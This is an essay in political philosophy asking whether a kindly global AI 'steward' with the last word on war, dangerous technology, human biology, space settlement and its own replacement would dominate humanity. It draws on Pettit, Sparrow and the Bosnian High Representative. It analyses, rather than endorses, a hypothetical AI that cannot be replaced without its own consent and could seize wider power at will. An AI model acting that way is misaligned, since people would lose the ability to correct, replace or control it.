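# Collective domination of humanity by a global AI steward

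## The kindly steward and the idea of domination

In political philosophy, republicanism is the view that people are free only when nobody holds unchecked power over them. The name comes from the Roman republic, not from any modern party. On this view, a slave whose kind master never gives orders is still unfree, because the master could start giving them tomorrow and the slave could not stop it. Republicans call this condition domination. They have written mostly about individuals, such as slaves, wives and employees, and about citizens facing their government. Collective domination is the same condition applied to what people decide and do together. For example, a foreign power might leave a country's inhabitants alone in their daily lives but keep the final say over the country's affairs.

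A few philosophers have recently applied the idea of domination to artificial intelligence. Most worries about powerful AI concern the harm it might do. The republican worry is that people might be unfree under an AI system even if it governed well and did no harm. One fixed case makes it easier to discuss whether this would be true of humanity as a whole.

### The case

Imagine an AI system, the steward, that oversees the whole world and is both kind and competent. Everyone's basic liberties are secure under it. People speak, worship, marry, move house, change jobs and trade as they like, and human courts, with the steward's support, protect them when a neighbour or an employer gets in the way. The steward never meddles in private life. Parliaments and town councils still exist and settle most public business. On five matters, however, the steward has the last word:

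- war and peace
- which dangerous technologies anyone may build
- which changes people may make to human biology
- the settlement of space
- its own replacement

People can debate these matters, vote on them and petition the steward, which listens and usually agrees. When it disagrees, its decision stands. Because of the fifth item, no human vote can take back the other four without the steward's consent.

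The closest published counterpart to the steward is the "bounded superintelligent authority" in Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). This is an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with a constitutional role in a limited field, such as checking compliance with treaties, while national and local bodies keep authority over everything else. It is more constrained than the steward. Its mandate lapses unless human institutions renew it, and they have a formal right to suspend, replace or dissolve it, which the steward's subjects lack. Rost concludes that it would still have dominating power, even if it sincerely tried to do its job, because a right to override is worth little to people who cannot use it in practice.

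Rost is cautious about the verdict because republican theory developed among governors and governed of roughly equal intelligence. Rost doubts that anyone yet knows what it would mean to contest the decisions of something that outclasses its critics on every subject, which is a reason to work through the definitions slowly.

### Interference and domination

In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) builds up the idea of domination from a single choice. Pettit has done more than anyone to revive republican thought, and most of the later debate uses his terms. He defines a choice as a set of options that exclude one another, cover all the possibilities and are up to the chooser. Another agent interferes in the choice by intentionally removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or by credibly threatening to do so.

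Someone can remove an option by force or by controlling an agenda, as when the chair of a meeting keeps a motion from reaching the floor. Replacing an option usually means attaching a penalty to it. A new fine for speaking at a rally, for example, replaces the option of speaking freely with that of speaking and being fined. Pettit points out in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that rewards work differently. Because the chooser can turn a reward down, the offer adds an option and leaves the old ones unchanged. Misrepresentation covers both lies and subtler manipulation of how someone understands the options.

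Uncontrolled power is the power to interfere at will, unchecked by the people subject to it. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, describes it as an ability to interfere intentionally "without your permission or control". Older texts, including his own, use the term "arbitrary power", which misleads readers who take "arbitrary" to mean capricious or unfair. Pettit means only that the power is unchecked. Someone can hold arbitrary power and use it impeccably for a lifetime, so the steward's power could be arbitrary even if all its decisions were excellent.

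Domination is subjection to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not the agent ever uses it. Freedom in the republican sense is non-domination. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Pettit said that for the Romans, being free meant having no boss. He gave the modern example of an employer who has the power to fire a worker for speaking out about the government. At election time the employer is indulgent and lets the worker say anything. Pettit says the worker has latitude but not liberty, because the employer ultimately decides whether the worker may speak.

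The main rival to this account is Isaiah Berlin's, on which only actual interference takes freedom away. Berlin compared options to doors and held that a free person finds all of them open, even those they don't want to go through. Otherwise prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. Pettit accepts the point about prisoners but adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the open doors at will. Anyone who walks through does so because the doorkeeper allows it, and Pettit calls the doorkeeper's position standby control. The steward is such a doorkeeper for five doors. Its power is narrow, but Pettit also grades domination by how long the power lasts and how easily it can be used, and the steward's power rates about as high as possible on both.

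Not everyone accepts that an agent can dominate others without using its power. According to *Domination*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate, the most common objection is that this definition is too broad. Strong people could overpower weak ones, and carers could hurt their patients. If merely having such abilities counts as domination, then domination is everywhere and hardly worth complaining about. One answer is to count only what an agent could do without risking sanction from other people or the state. Pettit instead distinguishes between interference that is possible *for* an agent, because it already has the power, and the possibility *that* some agent will acquire such power later. He counts only the first as domination. Both answers narrow the definition, but the steward still meets it, because it already has its power and nobody can punish it.

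The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a view that is more awkward for the case against the steward, that dormant power may dominate only because it has been used before, against the same people or people like them. Workers, for example, may fear a boss who has never acted against them because they have watched him fire others. The steward has no such past, so anyone who holds this view could reasonably say that it dominates nobody, at least until it first overrules a human vote. Pettit and his allies would reply that people in the paradigm cases want more than a promise of good behaviour, and that even a slave with a gentle owner has reason to want emancipation.

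### Basic liberties and the eyeball test

Republicans do not treat every exposure to someone else's power as grave. For Pettit, domination in a given choice may always be bad to some extent, but it is clearly objectionable only when it affects the basic liberties. These are the choices people need to flourish in their society, and Pettit lists thought and speech, association and religion, occupation and residence, and certain rights of ownership and exchange. The details vary with culture and technology, and each society has to define them in its laws and norms.

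A liberty must meet two conditions to go on the list, and the second half of the steward problem depends on them. First, everyone must be able to exercise it at the same time. Driving on whichever side of the road one likes fails this condition, which is why there are rules of the road. Second, the liberty must keep its appeal when many people exercise it at once. Addressing an assembly whenever one pleases fails this condition, Pettit notes, because nobody enjoys speaking while everyone else is speaking, so assemblies adopt rules of order.

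Pettit uses the eyeball test as a rule of thumb for how much protection is enough. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference based on someone's power to interfere with them. The test depends on whether people have good reason for fear or deference, not on whether they feel it, so a timid person who cringes before equals is still free, while a slave who defiantly stares the master down is not. People can pass the test without having equal wealth or influence. A citizen who travels by private plane and one who travels by bus can meet as equals so long as the first has no unchecked power over the second.

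The steward's subjects are clearly free from domination by one another, since the courts can break any hold that a husband, landlord or company has over them. It is harder to say whether the steward dominates them.

### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, gave the best-known republican answer. He begins with computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark about computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who fear superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, have concluded that we should make it friendly, so that it cares about human interests. Sparrow replies that success would leave humanity in the position of well-treated pets, like a dog that has the run of the house only as long as its owner allows it.

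Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, who thinks the loss might not be so bad, lays the reasoning out in numbered steps, roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Whoever wants freedom should want nothing to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could interfere in our choices without our control.
4. So nobody should want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

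The third step needs the most argument. The obvious objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only to serve people's interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. Pettit's early work gives this objection some support, since it counted interference as arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. Sparrow answers that the friendly AI does track human interests, but nothing forces it to. It is therefore still a dictator, even if a benevolent one. Interference that serves someone's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could effectively contest and resist it.

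A defender of friendly AI might instead propose that the AI ask people what they want and then carry it out, as an executive serves a legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this and agrees that an AI can be a tool for human ends. But he says a free people's government must be "hostage to reason". It has to justify itself in terms citizens accept, and when it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. The literature on superintelligence assumes that such a system could defeat human attempts to limit its power. If so, the AI would consult people only for as long as it chose to.

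Defenders of the steward might also fall back on supposing that the AI will never want to act against humanity. Sparrow admits that this strains republican intuitions, and his case is weakest here. He replies that the AI still *could* act against people if it wanted to, and that only an AI unable to form the wish would leave them free. He then doubts whether anything with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent, and whether human beings could impose them on a superintelligence. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Pettit has allowed that an internal block can reduce domination if it disables the agent as a deep neurosis does, putting interference "cognitively off the menu". Ordinary goodwill is much weaker than such a block, but a steward completely unable to abuse its position might meet Pettit's condition. Sparrow's doubts about whether one could be built do not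 settle what objection its subjects could raise against it.

Sparrow also applies the eyeball test. He writes that looking into a superintelligence's security cameras would reassure nobody, since people would not be its equals. They would have every incentive to pander to it, as cats and dogs do to their owners, and they would find it hard to make plans while wondering how their superior might take them. Part of this goes beyond what Pettit's test supports. Sparrow treats the test as a guide to whether people *feel* dominated, whereas Pettit cares about whether they have good reason for fear or deference. A relationship fails the test when one party has unchecked power over the other, and inferior intelligence is no more a failure than inferior wealth. The test therefore mostly restates the third step more vividly. The prediction about pandering does add something, because it describes a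 burden that people might bear every day under an AI that never harmed them.

He concludes that a guarantee of benevolence would be "cold comfort", and that anyone who believes research may lead to superintelligence should ask whether to do the research at all. He allows that there could be circumstances in which people ought to accept the position of pets, but he would still call that prospect a threat.

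### A steward outside private life

Sparrow says that the AI would have power to interfere in "humanity's choices", but his examples are mostly of one master and one subordinate: an owner and a pet, a boss and an employee, a man and a woman he has power over. Only his comparison with a government and its citizens concerns a body of people, and he uses it to explain what a check on power is. He did not need to distinguish the domination of individuals from the domination of humanity as a whole, because a superintelligence that could, in his phrase, "eat us" has power over every choice of every person. If it dominates each person in this way, the claim that it dominates humanity needs no separate argument.

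The steward separates collective domination from the domination of individuals, but only if it is unable to meddle in private life. If it merely chooses not to, it is the kind master again, every individual lives under its standby control, and Sparrow's argument applies to each of them. Rost gives reasons to doubt that limits on the steward would last: legislatures impressed by its results would give it more to do, emergencies would push it past its mandate, and the borders between fields are vague. These are serious doubts about whether anyone could build a limited steward, but they do not show what would be wrong with one. The argument here therefore assumes that the courts that protect individuals answer to human beings, that the steward cannot overrule them, and that it cannot turn its five powers into power over anyone's speech, faith, work or home.

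It is hard to say who has a complaint against the limited steward. Nobody need fear it in any choice on Pettit's list of basic liberties. The five reserved matters could not be on that list, because a basic liberty is something each person can exercise whatever others are doing, and no one can decide in that way that the world will make peace. Pettit holds that domination is clearly objectionable only where it affects the basic liberties, and he is willing to assume that the domination of a collective matters, if at all, through its effect on the individuals in it. A sceptic could conclude from this that the limited steward wrongs nobody.

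The sceptic is too quick in one respect, because decisions about the five matters do affect individuals. A couple may want a genetic change for their children that the steward forbids, and a chemist may be barred from a line of research. But every government, including a democratic one, closes some options to some people, and republicans do not think that every law makes citizens unfree. They require that those who live under a law control the power that made it. Pettit therefore has a separate category, public domination, for subjection to whoever governs. The couple's complaint against the steward, if they have one, must be that neither they nor everyone else together had the final say, and not just that they lost an option.

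The question is whether people who are secure in their individual lives can still be unfree because a steward has the final say over what they do together, even if the steward is kind and decides well.

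## How a people can be unfree while its members live freely

Early republican writers held that people who live under someone else's final say are unfree, however secure they are in their private lives. In *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998), the historian Quentin Skinner traced how seventeenth-century English political writers argued that people can be free only if they live in a free state, meaning one whose laws come from the will of its own citizens. A person is unfree when someone else's will decides what their body does, and these writers thought a political body could be unfree in the same way. It could lose its freedom to a foreign conqueror, or to a ruler at home whose powers the citizens did not control.

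On this view, a ruler's power to block laws can make a state unfree even if he seldom uses it. Parliament's supporters argued this in England in the 1640s, when Charles I claimed a "negative voice", the right to refuse his assent to bills that Parliament had passed. They said that a Parliament that could legislate only with the king's agreement depended on his will, and so did the nation it represented. American colonists and their British friends made a similar argument about taxation in the 1760s and 1770s. London's taxes were light, but the scientist and preacher Joseph Priestley pointed out that a parliament able to make the colonists pay one penny could also make them pay the last penny they had.

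The steward has a veto over the whole world on its five reserved matters. The old slogan about free states does not settle the case against it, because the slogan can mean two things. The first is that free states treat their citizens better, which is a generalisation about human rulers, and a steward assumed to be kind would be an exception. The second is that living in an unfree state is itself a way of being unfree. Only the second reading counts against the steward, and comparing a state to a human body does little to support it. A club can lose its premises without any of its members losing a home, so anyone who defends this reading has to explain why a state's loss of freedom would make its citizens unfree.

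### Private and public domination

Pettit distinguishes private domination, by other people or private bodies, from public domination, by whoever governs. In 2016 he gave the example of a people under a benevolent colonial government whose laws protect them so well from one another that any two of them can pass the eyeball test. But their protection depends on the government's good will, because they could not force it to keep serving them well, and it could treat some or all of them very badly if it chose. Pettit says the example would work as well with a benevolent local elite or despot, so the problem is not that the rulers are foreign.

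Pettit's example of a colonial government does not settle whether the limited steward's power also counts as public domination, because the colonial government can interfere in any part of its subjects' lives and the steward cannot. The answer depends on what it would take for people to control whoever governs them.

A state cannot obey every citizen, because citizens disagree. Pettit thinks obeying the majority is not enough either, since a permanent ethnic or religious minority would then live under somebody else's will. He argues that the state should act on terms that all citizens, or at least all who accept that they are not special, go along with imposing on it. These terms are shared standards, such as equality or the rule of law, that emerge from long public argument. Citizens impose them by making sure officials who flout them meet opposition and lose their posts. Officials may have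 some discretion within those limits.

He offers the tough-luck test as a rule of thumb for whether a people has this much control. Suppose the government decides to build a prison in a neighbourhood. If the residents have no reason to see a hostile, indifferent or partial will behind the decision, they can put it down to bad luck, as they would a flood.

The couple whose request for a genetic change the steward turned down could come close to passing this test. They know that the steward is kind, so they have no reason to suspect hostility or bias. But Pettit's residents can see the prison as bad luck because it comes from a system whose terms they and everyone else imposed. The couple were turned down on one agent's judgment, and neither they nor anyone else set the terms on which it judges. The steward's kindness satisfies the wording of the test without providing the popular control that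 Pettit meant the test to detect.

### How a watcher controls without acting

Pettit's article *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) has a more exact account of how an agent can shape what others do while seeming to do nothing. It starts from control in general. One agent controls another's choice when three conditions hold:

1. The controller has a preference about what the other chooses.
2. The controller acts on that preference, or stands ready to.
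3. The other is therefore more likely to choose as the controller prefers than they would be in the controller's absence.

The size of the rise in probability is the degree of control. If the controller wants X,

degree of control = P(X with the controller present) − P(X with the controller absent).

Some control of this kind is harmless. A friend who gives someone a good reason to see a doctor makes it likelier that they will go, but leaves them free to ignore the advice. Pettit calls control alien when it works by undermining the chooser's options, and not by giving reasons or acting with the chooser's permission. (Whether an AI could act with humanity's permission depends on whose will it would be carrying out.)

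He describes three means of alien control. The most obvious is interference. A controller can also watch what others choose and stay ready to interfere if they choose wrongly, like the doorkeeper who leaves the doors open. The third means is intimidation, in which people adjust their choices in advance because they believe somebody is watching them in this way. For example, a parliament that expects a veto may quietly drop a bill, so no veto is ever recorded.

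An example with invented numbers shows how the measure works. Suppose humanity must choose between option X, a moratorium on settling Mars, and option Y, going ahead at once. Left alone, it would choose X with probability 0.6. Now add a steward that wants the moratorium and watches the vote. If humanity votes for X, the steward does nothing. If humanity votes for Y, the steward steps in and gets its way seven times out of eight. The probability of X becomes

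0.6 + (0.4 × 7/8) = 0.95,

so the steward's degree of control is 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35. Even so, humanity would get what it voted for in 65 cases out of 100: the 60 in which it votes for X, and the 5 in which it votes for Y and the steward fails to stop it.

The measure also captures control that a count of vetoes would miss. Suppose people come to expect the steward's veto, and enough of them give up on Y that the vote goes to X with probability 0.9. If the steward then vetoes half of the remaining votes for Y, the probability of X is again 0.95 and the degree of control is again 0.35. But the steward now vetoes only one vote in twenty, down from about one in three, so a historian who counted vetoes would wrongly conclude that humanity had become freer.

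### A steward that does not mind

The measure gives the wrong result when the steward has no preference. If the steward does not care whether people settle Mars now or later but keeps the power to decide, Pettit's first condition is not met. Humanity chooses X with probability 0.6, as it would have done alone, and the degree of control is zero. But the steward could still overrule the vote if it came to care, so humanity's position has not changed under the definition of domination as subjection to uncontrolled power.

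The same invented numbers, with the steward again succeeding seven times out of eight when it steps in, give these results:

| | Probability of X | Probability of Y | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steward | 0.60 | 0.40 | none |
| Steward wants X | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Steward wants Y | 0.075 | 0.925 | 0.525 |
| Steward has no preference | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

The steward's measured control is higher when it wants Y, but only because humanity was less inclined to choose Y. A steward that always happened to want whatever humanity was certain to choose would also score zero. This matters for the original case because the steward there usually agrees with people, and on the 2010 measure a steward has less control the more its wishes match theirs. On that measure, a slave's owner could reduce his control over the slave by acquiring the slave's tastes, which republicans can hardly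 accept as a way for the slave to become free.

One way to repair the measure is to compare what would happen under different preferences. With a steward that wants X, humanity ends up with X 95 per cent of the time, and with one that wants Y, only 7.5 per cent. The gap is 0.875, which is exactly the steward's success rate of seven in eight. This is no coincidence. If humanity would choose X with probability *p* and the steward succeeds with probability *r* whenever it steps in, then the gap is

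[*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*] − *p*(1 − *r*) = *r*.

The repaired measure no longer depends on humanity's own leanings, only on the steward's ability to get its way. An indifferent steward and an agreeable one both score 0.875, as they should if domination depends on power. Pettit did not propose this repair, but it fits his later definitions, which refer only to what the dominating agent can do, not to what it wants.

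The 2010 measure shows how much a controller is currently altering people's choices, which they would notice, while the repaired measure shows how much they depend on the controller. A people under an indifferent steward depends on it almost completely but has nothing to notice, so anyone who thinks domination must affect how people act will deny that they are dominated. Republicans therefore have to explain why a power that nobody feels or uses is still a wrong.

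### Powers that exist and powers that might

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who rejects the republican account, argues that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, then everyone is always unfree, because any large enough group of their neighbours could band together and overpower them. He calls republicans "possibilists", people who complain about what happens in some imaginary world when nothing bad is happening in this one.

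Pettit answered in 2026 that interference is not yet possible *for* the neighbours as a group, because they have not formed a gang. It is only possible *that* they will form one. That possibility gives people a reason to worry in proportion to how likely it is. Pettit says an agent that already has the power to interfere gives them a further reason, because they are under its power now. This further reason is equally strong however unlikely the agent is to act.

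He adds that agents must know about their power before they can dominate anyone with it. He imagines someone walking into a café full of hostile racists. If each customer knows that the others would back them up in taunting the newcomer or ordering them to leave, the customers already dominate the newcomer as a group. If each would gladly join in but does not know that the others would, their power is only potential. By the same reasoning, an AI system that could disable the world's electricity grids but did not know it could would not yet dominate anyone.

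By Pettit's criterion, the steward dominates humanity because it exists, has the five powers, and knows that it has them. A steward that nobody has built does not dominate people today, though they may have excellent reasons to fear that someone will build one, and those reasons grow with the probability. The case of an indifferent steward also isolates the point on which Pettit and Kolodny disagree. Such a steward is very unlikely to interfere, so its power is almost the only reason left to worry about it. Pettit takes the slave of a kind master as proof that this reason has weight. Kolodny thinks such examples get their force from the slave's inferior rank instead, so they cannot settle the disagreement.

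Pettit's line is harder to draw for a very capable AI than for a crowd in a café. He treats the case where an agent already on the scene might gain the resources to dominate as a mere possibility. This seems right for human beings. A neighbour who might one day buy the company someone works for is not yet their boss. But suppose an AI has no authority over the courts today and could get it within a week at any time it chose. Saying that it lacks the power to interfere in private life sounds like a technicality. If an agent can acquire a power at will, it is more natural to say that it can already interfere but would take longer to do so. The assumption that the limited steward cannot turn its five powers into power over private life therefore has to exclude this indirect route as well as direct orders to judges.

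### From a dominated state to dominated citizens

So far this establishes, at most, that the steward has power over what humanity decides together. The sceptic's question was what that has to do with the freedom of any particular person. Since Pettit does not think that groups matter in themselves (a separate dispute), he needs to get from a state under outside power to citizens who are unfree. His argument runs roughly as follows:

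1. Citizens are free from public domination only if they control the state that governs them.
2. An outside power can interfere at will in some of the state's decisions, so the state acts under constraints that it does not itself endorse.
3. What the state does therefore depends partly on the outside power's will.
4. To that extent, the citizens do not control the state.
5. The state makes the laws that citizens live under, so the outside power's will reaches them through it.
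6. The citizens are therefore subject to a power they do not control, even if the outsider never deals with any of them directly.

The second step matters because states often accept constraints. A country that signs a fishing treaty gives up some of its catch, but Pettit does not count this as domination, since the country opted into the limit. Humanity might have set up the steward by treaty too. A state that stays in a treaty it can leave still endorses the treaty's limits in some sense. But the steward's own replacement is the fifth reserved matter, so nobody could withdraw without the steward's consent, and the generation that signed the treaty would bind all later ones.

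The argument depends most on the move from the third step to the fourth. Citizens can lose control of their state to an outside power only if they had it to begin with. Under a dictator they had none, and a foreign power that dominates him is controlling someone who already dominated them. They might even gain if the foreign power made him behave better. This is why Pettit reserves the claim to freedom from outside domination for free peoples, whose states answer to them.

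Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, disputes this limit. She argues that whoever dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people in at least their constitutive power, which is their power to set up and replace the institutions that govern them. The dictator's subjects may have no say in his laws, but they might still overthrow him and set up a better government. If a foreign power would step in to prevent this, or to decide what came next, the subjects have lost a power they had even under the dictator. Gädeke's argument assumes less than Pettit's, and it fits the steward well. However much people control their existing governments, a steward that cannot be replaced without its own agreement takes away their power to change the arrangement.

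The fifth step is open to a different doubt. The step is clearest when an outside power makes a state do something to its citizens, but often the outside power only stops the state from acting. Pettit mentions a multinational company that threatens to leave unless a country weakens its workplace rules. If the threat works, employees lose protection against their bosses, so the company's power exposes them to private domination. The steward doesn't expose people in this way, because by assumption it supports the courts that protect them from one another. When it vetoes a war, most people's lives go on as before, but they lose a share in the decision. Pettit's argument counts that as a loss of freedom only if a citizen's control over the state is part of their freedom, as the first step asserts. Anyone who rejects the first step can accept the other steps and still think the steward's subjects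 are free.

There is an argument for this step, however. The state can fine, imprison and conscript people. If nobody outside it can check how it uses those powers, citizens are at its mercy however decently it behaves, and republicans propose popular control as the check. This reasoning is strong for a state whose powers extend to everything, but weakens as those powers narrow. Of the steward's five matters, dangerous technologies and human biology affect individuals directly, because the steward can forbid a chemist's research or a couple's treatment. There the steward acts as a government and could dominate people publicly without going through a state. On war and the settlement of space it acts more like a foreign power standing over human governments, and Pettit's six steps are needed. Both routes lead to public domination, but public domination supports a much more modest complaint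 than a slave's.

### A High Representative with the last word

Something like the steward's position has existed in Bosnia and Herzegovina since 1997. The Dayton Peace Agreement, which ended the war of 1992–1995, divided the country into two autonomous entities under a weak central government: the mainly Serb Republika Srpska and the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina. It also created the office of High Representative, a foreign official who oversees the agreement's civilian side. At a conference in Bonn in December 1997, the Peace Implementation Council, the group of governments and organisations that supervises the agreement, endorsed the High Representative's authority to impose laws and remove officials, still known as the Bonn powers. Bosnians hold elections, run their own parties and newspapers, and take their governments to court, but a person they did not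 choose can overrule the result.

The first holder to use the powers imposed a citizenship law within days of the conference, and later a national flag when the local parties could not agree on one. His successors went further. On a single day in June 2004, Paddy Ashdown, a former leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, removed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials, blaming their side for failing to arrest people wanted for war crimes. The office has published more than 900 decisions, some of which lift earlier bans, and has removed well over a hundred officials. As the Mars example showed, such counts are a poor guide to how much control the office has. In years with few decisions, it might have left Bosnian politicians alone, or they might have learned what it would not tolerate.

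The best-known attack on the office, Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin's 2003 essay *Travails of the European Raj*, compared it with British rule in India, whose liberal defenders had thought that unaccountable but enlightened government would prepare Indians to govern themselves. Knaus and Martin objected that the High Representative interpreted the limits of the office's own mandate and could dismiss a president or a mayor with no appeal to an independent body. Powers meant for the postwar emergency had become an ordinary way to govern. The critique is republican in that it does not depend on the office having bad motives or making bad laws. It is also partly a prediction that people will not learn to run a democracy while someone else makes the hard decisions for them.

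In 2005 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, took a more measured view. It thought the High Representative's powers had done good after the war but were hard to reconcile with democracy if they continued, and it wanted them phased out. Bosnia's Constitutional Court tried to check those powers. In 2000 it ruled that it could review laws the High Representative imposed as if parliament had passed them, and in 2006 it found that officials whom his office had dismissed had no effective way to challenge their dismissal. The following year the High Representative ordered courts to reject any case disputing his decisions unless he had agreed to it in advance. This is a clear example of what republicans object to, power that the people subject to it cannot check.

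The last full holder, the German politician Christian Schmidt, was an unelected official who used the powers repeatedly. He changed election rules on the night of the 2022 general election, after the polls had closed, and in 2023 he issued a decree that made it a crime to disobey the High Representative's decisions. A Bosnian court then convicted Milorad Dodik, the elected president of Republika Srpska, under that decree. According to PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, the court sentenced him to a year in prison, later converted to a fine, and banned him from public office for six years. The election commission revoked his mandate on 6 August 2025 because of the conviction.

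In Dnevni avaz's *Pravni ekspert Nedim Ademović za “Avaz”: Bonske ovlasti se neće ukinuti* (2026), the lawyer Nedim Ademović defended the office, arguing that only the Constitutional Court, working with it, was holding the state together. There is evidence that the state could break apart. In the latest report to the United Nations, summarised in Federalna's *Izvješće visokog predstavnika UN-u* (2026), the High Representative accused the authorities in Republika Srpska of ignoring binding court rulings and trying to set up separate structures, which could divide the country in practice. But both the office and Republika Srpska, its loudest critic, are parties to this dispute. The Republic of Srpska (2026) told the UN Security Council that the office had for years been "illegally ruling BiH by decree" and had damaged the federal order set up at Dayton.

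Ademović's defence may be a good reason to keep the office for now, but a benevolent colonial government could defend itself in the same way. The defence does not show that Bosnians control the power that has the final say over them. It is still a problem for Pettit's argument, because the fourth step requires a state that citizens would otherwise control. The Dayton constitution gives Serb, Croat and Bosniak representatives ways to block one another, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that it discriminated against Jews and Roma by barring them from the presidency. If party leaders can paralyse the state, removing the High Representative might only give them the final say, so a Bosniak voter could reasonably think that the office protects her from worse masters.

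Gädeke's version of the complaint is stronger here. The constitution was an annex to the peace treaty, negotiated at an American air base, and Bosnians never voted on it. They do not choose the High Representative and cannot vote to close the office. Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) reported that the Peace Implementation Council's steering board met in June but failed to choose a successor to Schmidt, who had announced his resignation in May. Mavrak (2026), in *Upravni odbor PIC-a i dalje bez odluke o novom visokom predstavniku*, reported that the United States was insisting on an Italian diplomat, while the Europeans wanted a French one who they believed would better represent the European Union's interests in the country. The governments arguing over who would hold power over Bosnians were not answerable to them.

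The board made an American diplomat, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative from 1 July. According to Federalna's *PIC bez dogovora o novom visokom predstavniku, Crishock ostaje na čelu OHR-a* (2026), he has all the powers of the office while he holds it. By 30 October there was still no successor, as Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026) reported, and Russia, which wants the office closed, disputed that an acting High Representative had any legal standing. Foreign governments had passed the powers from one foreign official to another, much as a slave might pass to an heir, and the uncertainty gave Bosnians no more control over them.

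The High Representative is still a weaker master than the steward would be. The governments on the steering board can restrain or replace the office's holder, local police and courts must enforce its decisions, and Dodik defied it for years before he lost his post. The conditions for closing the office are also published, in a list called the 5+2 agenda, and include settling who owns state property. In the latest report, the High Representative found no progress on the agenda between April and October 2026. Bosnians still have a way to end the office's power without its consent, although outsiders decide whether they have met the conditions.

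## Whose freedom is lost, the group's or its members'

Normative individualism is the view that nothing about a group matters except what it means for individuals. Pettit, Gädeke and Kolodny all accept this view, which creates a problem for anyone who objects to the limited steward. When the High Representative overrules Bosnia's parliament, most Bosnians go to the same jobs and come home to the same families the next day. If the steward vetoes a war and every individual life likewise goes on as before, anyone who says that humanity has lost its freedom has to identify the people who are worse off.

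In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), the philosopher G. A. Cohen described a group that lacks a freedom each of its members has. Ten people are in a locked room with a single key. Any of them can use the key to leave, but the door will let only one person out and then lock for good. As long as nobody moves, each of the ten is free to leave, because no one would get in their way. But the ten are not free to leave together, because nine must stay. Counting each person's freedoms separately would miss this. It would also miss the steward's power, since no individual ever had the final say over war and peace. So it makes sense to call a group unfree even when each member is free. Whether anyone has a complaint is a separate question, and ten people who liked the room might have none.

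### Pettit's answers

Pettit has always held that the complaint against domination belongs to individuals, though his reasons have changed. In *Republicanism* (1997), as Gädeke quotes him, a dominated agent "will always have to be an individual person or persons". Someone may aim their power at a group, but they dominate its members, "in a collective identity or capacity or aspiration". In 2001 he accepted that his underlying idea of freedom applies to groups as well as people. He still rejected collective freedom as a political goal, because a state that pursued it might sacrifice the freedom of the group's members.

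Pettit's later work on international relations treats states as agents that others can dominate. In 2010 he linked this to citizens by arguing that an outsider with alien control over what people do as a corporate body also has alien control over those people. He also called collective domination an evil in itself, other things being equal. By 2016 he had dropped that claim and wrote that he saw nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body as such. He values freedom because people need it to function well as agents. Whatever else they want from life, they will want to pursue it without having to watch the powerful. A corporation or a state has no life of its own that could go better or worse in this way, so the loss that matters is its members' loss of control. He kept this focus on individuals in 2026.

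This keeps faith with normative individualism, but it makes each person's loss look tiny. Suppose that five billion adults voted on the Mars moratorium, each as likely to vote one way as the other. The chance that a given person's vote would decide the result is about

√(2/π*n*), with *n* = 5 billion,

or roughly 1 in 89,000. If the electorate leaned even slightly, with each person 51 per cent likely to vote for the moratorium, the chance would be zero for all practical purposes. A steward that took away nothing but people's chance of casting the deciding vote would have taken almost nothing from anyone.

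Pettit thinks citizens control a state by jointly imposing terms on it, so he does not measure their control by who casts the deciding vote. On this view, people have control only together, and it cannot be divided into five billion equal shares. A normative individualist will then want to know how losing it harms each of them. Gädeke's theory is the most careful attempt to explain this.

### Three accounts of a dominated group

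What it means to dominate a group depends on what a group is. On the account Gädeke calls reductionist, a group is a number of individuals, and its intentions are a summary of theirs. Saying that a foreign power dominates a country is then shorthand for saying that it dominates many of the citizens individually. The steward would dominate the couple who wanted the genetic change and the chemist who wanted to do the research, and its domination of humanity would consist only of such individual cases. Gädeke objects that this account leaves no room for the republican demand that states be free from one another, since it reduces any such demand to the claims of individuals.

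The collectivist account, at the other extreme, gives the group a mind distinct from its members' minds, so an outsider could dominate the group without dominating anyone in it. Gädeke objects that defenders of group minds describe them in metaphors and never explain how the members' own reasoning contributes to them. The account also removes the connection between a free state and free citizens, which was why republicans cared about free states. If humanity could be unfree in this sense without any human being affected, a normative individualist need not care.

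Her own account borrows from the theory Pettit developed with the philosopher Christian List about group agents, which are organised groups that form judgments and act on them as a unit. On their view, a group's judgments depend entirely on its members' attitudes, but counting members' views on a question does not always reveal the group's view on it. The argument for this comes from a puzzle known as the discursive dilemma.

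### The discursive dilemma

Suppose that an assembly of three people has agreed to permit a gene therapy if it is both safe and reversible, and otherwise to forbid it. All three accept this rule, but they disagree about the facts:

| | Is it safe? | Is it reversible? | Should the assembly permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter B | Yes | No | No |
| Voter C | No | Yes | No |
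| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each voter's are consistent. Majorities of two to one find the therapy safe, find it reversible, and want to forbid it, even though the assembly's own rule requires it to permit the therapy. If the rule also required the therapy to be affordable, and each voter doubted a different one of the three conditions, the assembly would find every condition met by two to one while all three members opposed the therapy.

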